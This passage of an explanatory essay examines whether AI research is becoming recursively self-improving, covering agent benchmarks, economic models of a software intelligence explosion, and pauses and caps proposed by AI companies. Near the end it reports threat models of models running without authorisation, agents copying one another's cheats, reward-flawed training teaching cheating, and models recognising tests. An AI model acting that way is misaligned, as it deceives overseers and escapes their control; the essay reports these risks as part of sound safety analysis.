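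The 52-fold speed-up is useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has and is not a speed-up in real training. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains frontier models, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1 percent.

OpenAI uses tests like this to decide how dangerous a model is. On 17 November 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it had released to the public. Its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell short. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant that a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The level above, Critical, was for fully automated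 AI research or a sustained, very large speed-up. OpenAI gave the models five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
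| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task, with limited time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model for a machine-learning competition, ranked against reference entries |

According to therandomarchivist, Astra cut NanoGPT training time by an average of 42.87 percent and Sol cut it by 14.59 percent. Those are speed-ups of 1.75 and 1.17 times, in short experiments on a single type of chip. Mowshowitz calls Astra's result a huge jump, but doubts that the five tests give a full picture without the experience of using the model internally. Each test has a definite target that the model did not choose. Debugging failed experiments comes closest to judging research, but even in that test the answer is a known cause.

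Agents can now handle more than isolated steps. In a test called RSI Arena, published in October, ten leading AI agents each received a raw language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten managed to train the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, typically closed 76 percent of the gap between the raw model and a professionally trained reference version.

Google's leaders have described the same trend without comparable figures. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. That collaboration falls short of Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed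 them up further over the next year. He had an incentive to emphasise faster progress to that audience.

### Is trial and error enough?

The strongest argument that this will lead to much faster progress applies the case for search to research itself. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work well, and Anthropic says it is becoming automatic. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude did the rest.

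A made-up example shows when running more experiments can make up for poorer judgement. Suppose that one in ten of a good researcher's ideas improves a model, compared with one in 50 of an AI agent's. Researchers who can carry out 100 experiments a month find ten improvements, while agents that carry out 1,000 find 20. But suppose each experiment needs so much compute that the company can run only 100 a month, whoever carries them out. The researchers still find ten improvements, but the agents find only two. The agents would need five times as much compute to match the researchers, so automating the labour doesn't replace good judgement.

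Experiments in AI research range from timing a piece of training code to testing a new architecture at full scale. Anthropic acknowledges that running an experiment still uses compute even when it takes almost no human time. It also reports that its staff, working with Claude, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. That suggests choosing among them has become a tighter constraint, which supports the view that judgement is what matters.

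Anthropic's best example of what agents can do by persistent trial and error comes from safety research. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The experiment stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training data, with some mistakes, and the researchers look for ways to keep the strong model from copying those mistakes. The score is

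(result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model gets 80 percent after training on correct answers, closing a quarter of the gap means reaching 65 percent.

Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, chose and ran their own experiments, and shared their findings with each other. They used about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Assuming ordinary working weeks, the two people spent about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. That extra time is a brute-force advantage, but it is cheap enough that many laboratories would pay for it.

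The weaknesses are what the argument about judgement would predict. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which means the agents had found methods that were partly specific to the small experiment. Somebody with good judgement might have noticed sooner that a method was unlikely to scale. Human researchers often make this mistake too, so it doesn't show that agents are worse at avoiding it.

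### Who should choose the next experiment?

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Claude models were shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

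The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, so a model could win often and still have worse judgement than the researcher overall. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are facing, so handing every decision to the model would fix many mistakes but spoil many good choices. It could still already be useful as a second opinion. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is better evidence for Anthropic's view that judgement may be one more skill that models are bad at for a while and then learn.

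Agents at OpenAI do little high-level research planning. The company sorted what its coding agents wrote into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The amount of text probably understates the agents' role in planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while building one takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, similarly says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

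The agents that wrote two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues are the clearest case of what goes wrong without that judgement. They gave up their best ideas with money left to test them, so it isn't clear that more trials would have helped. But those agents had no one to correct them, whereas Anthropic's argument assumes that people will keep setting the direction.

The newest evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. TasteVal, a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, measures progress in two ways, as therandomarchivist describes. Performance had recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on the compute used for experiments, but only about every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had worried that AI would become excellent at coding without learning which experiments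 were worth running. After seeing new results on AI's creativity and research judgement, he moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. But the fixed-budget measure is more relevant to a company short of compute, and its slower pace gives less support to a date as early as 2027.

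## Would the gains compound or fade, and why does the speed matter?

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That could be the start of a runaway process or a one-time gain. It depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and published estimates disagree on whether it does. If the gains compound, people will have less and less time to test each model before it helps to build the next.

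### A race between two effects

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed number of chips, and let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If both are 1, research effort has to double every time S doubles just to keep the pace steady.

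While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of S lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 0.87 times as long. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 times as long as the first. An endless series would take about 7.7 times as long as the first, the sum of 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …. With β = 1.25, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much work as the last and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress keeps slowing, and ten doublings take about 25 times as long as the first.

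Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on the return to research, r = λ/β. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates in the first example, where r is 1.25, and slows in the second, where r is 0.8.

No real system can double infinitely many times in a few months. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so r must eventually fall to zero. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, around a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in early 2025.

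An r below 1 rules out a runaway process, but progress could still be fast enough to be very disruptive within a year. For example, if the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 1.19 times as long, software improves more than a hundredfold in the first year and about eightfold in the second.

### How large is r?

No laboratory runs entirely on AI researchers yet, so economists estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the growth in efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth in staff at the leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

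Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including those in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
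| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so these figures can't settle the matter. Eth and Davidson reach their higher range by adjusting the historical data. They think better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, which the data leave out, might double r, and that new abilities might double it again. These adjustments are judgements, and the estimates they start from vary widely, with Epoch AI's central figures running from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

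Much of the disagreement is about how fast software improves. Genewein and colleagues assumed a threefold yearly gain, but they also cite *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimates a gain of about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains the method, which estimates how much of the rise at the frontier came from extra training compute and credits the rest to better software. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a threefold gain implies an r of about 1.3, and a sixfold gain implies about 2.1. A 1.5-fold gain, one estimate for small models, implies about 0.5.

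The newest evidence points towards the faster rates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and Kaplan said that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the newest models' compute attribute too little of the progress to software, so they probably underestimate how fast software is improving.

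But fast software progress raises r only if research effort grew more slowly. Tadepalli and most of the others measure that effort by counting researchers. Companies have also been buying far more chips for those researchers to use, and the chips may account for much of the progress.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is low for a taxi company with ten cars, which gains nothing by going from ten drivers to 100, and high for a farmer who can dig a ditch with one machine or many labourers. The table shows how research output changes when labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same, in a standard model that gives the two equal weight.

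| σ | Research output rises by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (taxis) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however much labour is added. At 0.5, even unlimited free labour can only double output. AI might then supply millions of researchers who spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies responded by raising compute per researcher more than in proportion. This implies that the two are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

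Whitfill and Wu then counted the near-frontier training runs a company could afford instead of its raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow with frontier models. Measured that way, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. Unlike the first estimate, this one suggests that extra research labor can't make up for a shortage of compute.

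The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff counts include people who aren't researchers. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it practically fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three.

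If σ really is below 1, software alone could cause an explosion only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, and if it were true, human researchers would already be enough to set off the explosion.

Ho and Whitfill explore a case in between, with σ equal to 1, compute given two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research output by only 26 percent, and r for language models falls by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, r is 1.04. Both weights are defensible, but r is high enough for acceleration only with the higher labour weight, and then only just.

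Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection in several ways. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers with plenty of time could remove bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on prompts and tools, which need little compute to test.

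These replies are good reasons to expect some substitution, but each has a limit. If frontier models keep growing, small experiments may become less informative about them. Past data may also overstate r, because researchers had a new scale of hardware to explore every year and could find the easy improvements at each one. With hardware fixed, researchers would have no new scales to explore. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, and put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 percent if the number of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

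How the companies use their chips is also some evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It would hardly have moved chips away from experiments on that scale unless it thought AI labour was worth it. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Anthropic's final training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. A company that needs modest compute to train a model but enormous compute to discover how to train it could run short of compute for experiments.

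Training also takes time. If each generation has to train for two months before it can do any research, a company can't produce ten generations in a year, however many AI researchers it has. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 percent as long as the one before, an unlimited number of runs would fit into eight months. At 90 percent, they would take 20 months. Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also improve the model, so this approach needs a higher r.

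### Many copies, or better ones?

In the simple model, a thousand weak researchers are equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that, by that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to improve in both capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, which is how little compute it needs to do them.

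Neither lower cost nor the ability to do more tasks is enough alone. If AI gets cheaper but can't do some essential task, progress is limited by how fast people do that task. If it learns every task but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, and the total number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. These suggest that each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, while the return on efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure mostly reflects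 ignorance about one input, the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model finds that efficiency is the more likely constraint, which may surprise readers who think AI lacks research judgement. Its estimate of capability assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they are long, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on their best ideas with time and money left. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Both simplifications make an explosion look more likely than it should.

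*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more productive each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must make researchers for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The paper takes r to be about 1, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

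They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in a company poll, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half, so the loop would fade without more chips and people. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

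This is one of the better reasons to doubt that a self-sustaining loop had begun by mid-2026. But it is an average over 16 months, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also describe how a loop could accelerate for a while and then stop. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon limit the overall speedup, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think that a loop limited to easily tested skills, such as coding and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one that improves AI at everything. A narrow loop would reach general intelligence only if its discoveries carried over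 to other skills, for example by producing a method that lets models learn quickly in unfamiliar settings.

### Progress in a straight line, and loops that switch on

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and that they progress roughly linearly. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better tools and make it possible to support far more scientists. The effort put into science has grown exponentially, but the pace of discovery has not, because each advance exposes a new bottleneck and the remaining problems are harder.

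The economic evidence supports part of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady growth took ever more research effort. But rising effort has achieved a lot in computing. Eth and Davidson report that the price of computing power halved five to seven times for each doubling of research spending on hardware, though they think those figures are somewhat too high. The number of human scientists also doesn't double each time their tools become twice as good, so science has had a much weaker feedback loop than the one AI companies might build.

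Part of the disagreement comes from the scale used to measure progress. On Epoch AI's index, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points, so if effective compute grows tenfold every year, the index rises in a straight line even though compute is growing exponentially. Chollet could therefore be right that progress is linear while AI research still changes very quickly.

In September 2026 Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrowed an idea from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements to AI:

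R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ (a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution) is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. Suppose a small improvement could make research 6 percent more productive, but only half of that gain gets through, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. R is then 6 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.5, so each improvement leads to a larger one.

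In this model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't show that a loop has begun. A loop can begin without anyone noticing, because its first effects look like ordinary progress. It can also end, because σ rises as the easy improvements within one approach run out, and R falls below 1 again unless a new idea makes more improvements possible.

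Companies can also start a loop together that none of them could sustain alone. If two similar companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own improvements and gain another 0.3 from each other's, the pair has an R of 1.1. Measuring one company's internal acceleration would therefore miss part of the process.

Burtsev's simulations show how much the timing could depend on the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, his illustrative path reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With weak feedback, and R below 1 throughout, AGI arrives only 2.7 years sooner, but superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner. With very strong feedback, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. He chose these inputs to show the range of outcomes, and nobody has measured R for a real company.

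### Less time to check each generation

Suppose, as in one of Eth and Davidson's examples, that software first doubles in a month and that r is 3. The next five doublings take 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 and 3 days. Software would have doubled six times during the 11 weeks METR spent studying how fast Anthropic was moving, and the models METR examined at the start would have been long out of date.

OpenAI's threat model for self-improving AI includes models running without authorisation and corrupted research, in which an AI system doing safety work or training a successor makes the results wrong, either deliberately or because it has learned to cheat. People can recover from corrupted research if they find the fault before they build anything on it. In a fast loop, several later generations of models might already depend on the faulty result, and the models checking it might have the same fault. Vaid's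 agents copied one another's cheating once a single cheat had been accepted, which suggests how a fault could spread without any plan.

A model running without authorisation is using compute, inside or outside the company, that nobody assigned to it. This is harder to spot when thousands of agents are legitimately starting experiments and copies of themselves. Eth and Davidson want companies to have security that can withstand well-resourced governments and the models themselves before letting AI speed up software progress beyond an agreed rate, such as five times the recent pace. They also want companies to get outside approval for major decisions.

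Cunningham and colleagues point out that laws, regulators and labour markets adjust slowly, and that a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries. A software explosion would also weaken one of the main tools of AI policy, because many proposals rely on tracking chips or testing models above a certain amount of training compute. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

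### What pauses and limits can buy

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

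The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A plausible reason is that a company can keep finding better algorithms while it waits, then train a better model when it starts. The delay also gives Anthropic six weeks to work on security before training begins, which may matter more than postponing the capabilities by a few days.

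The 14-day wait instead lengthens the time before a better model can help with research. In Burtsev's model, that time limits how fast a loop can amplify, however much compute a company has. But if a new generation normally takes six months to feed back into research, adding two weeks lowers the limit by only about 7 percent. If the cycle shrank to a few weeks, the wait would matter much more, provided Anthropic still observed it.

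Amodei's measures bind only one company, but on the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Jakub Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

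Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data that OpenAI published with the proposal but thought that the measure missed at least half the picture. OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. Kaplan made the same objection with figures from both companies, some of which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

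| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also worries that companies would game the measure, or would respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to cheat. Anthropic's recent larger models have scored slightly better than its smaller ones on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, although they may also be better at recognising a test.

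The case for capping perplexity is that it could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would fully apply to companies that had put all their effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

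Kaplan would rather combine several measures: benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. This combination seems better suited to the danger, since a loop could run on algorithmic gains that don't show up in pretraining loss. But it gives companies more numbers to dispute, and a limit that everyone can check is easier to enforce.

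Longer delays would need government involvement. In July the AI Futures Project called for holding off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In a separate letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.
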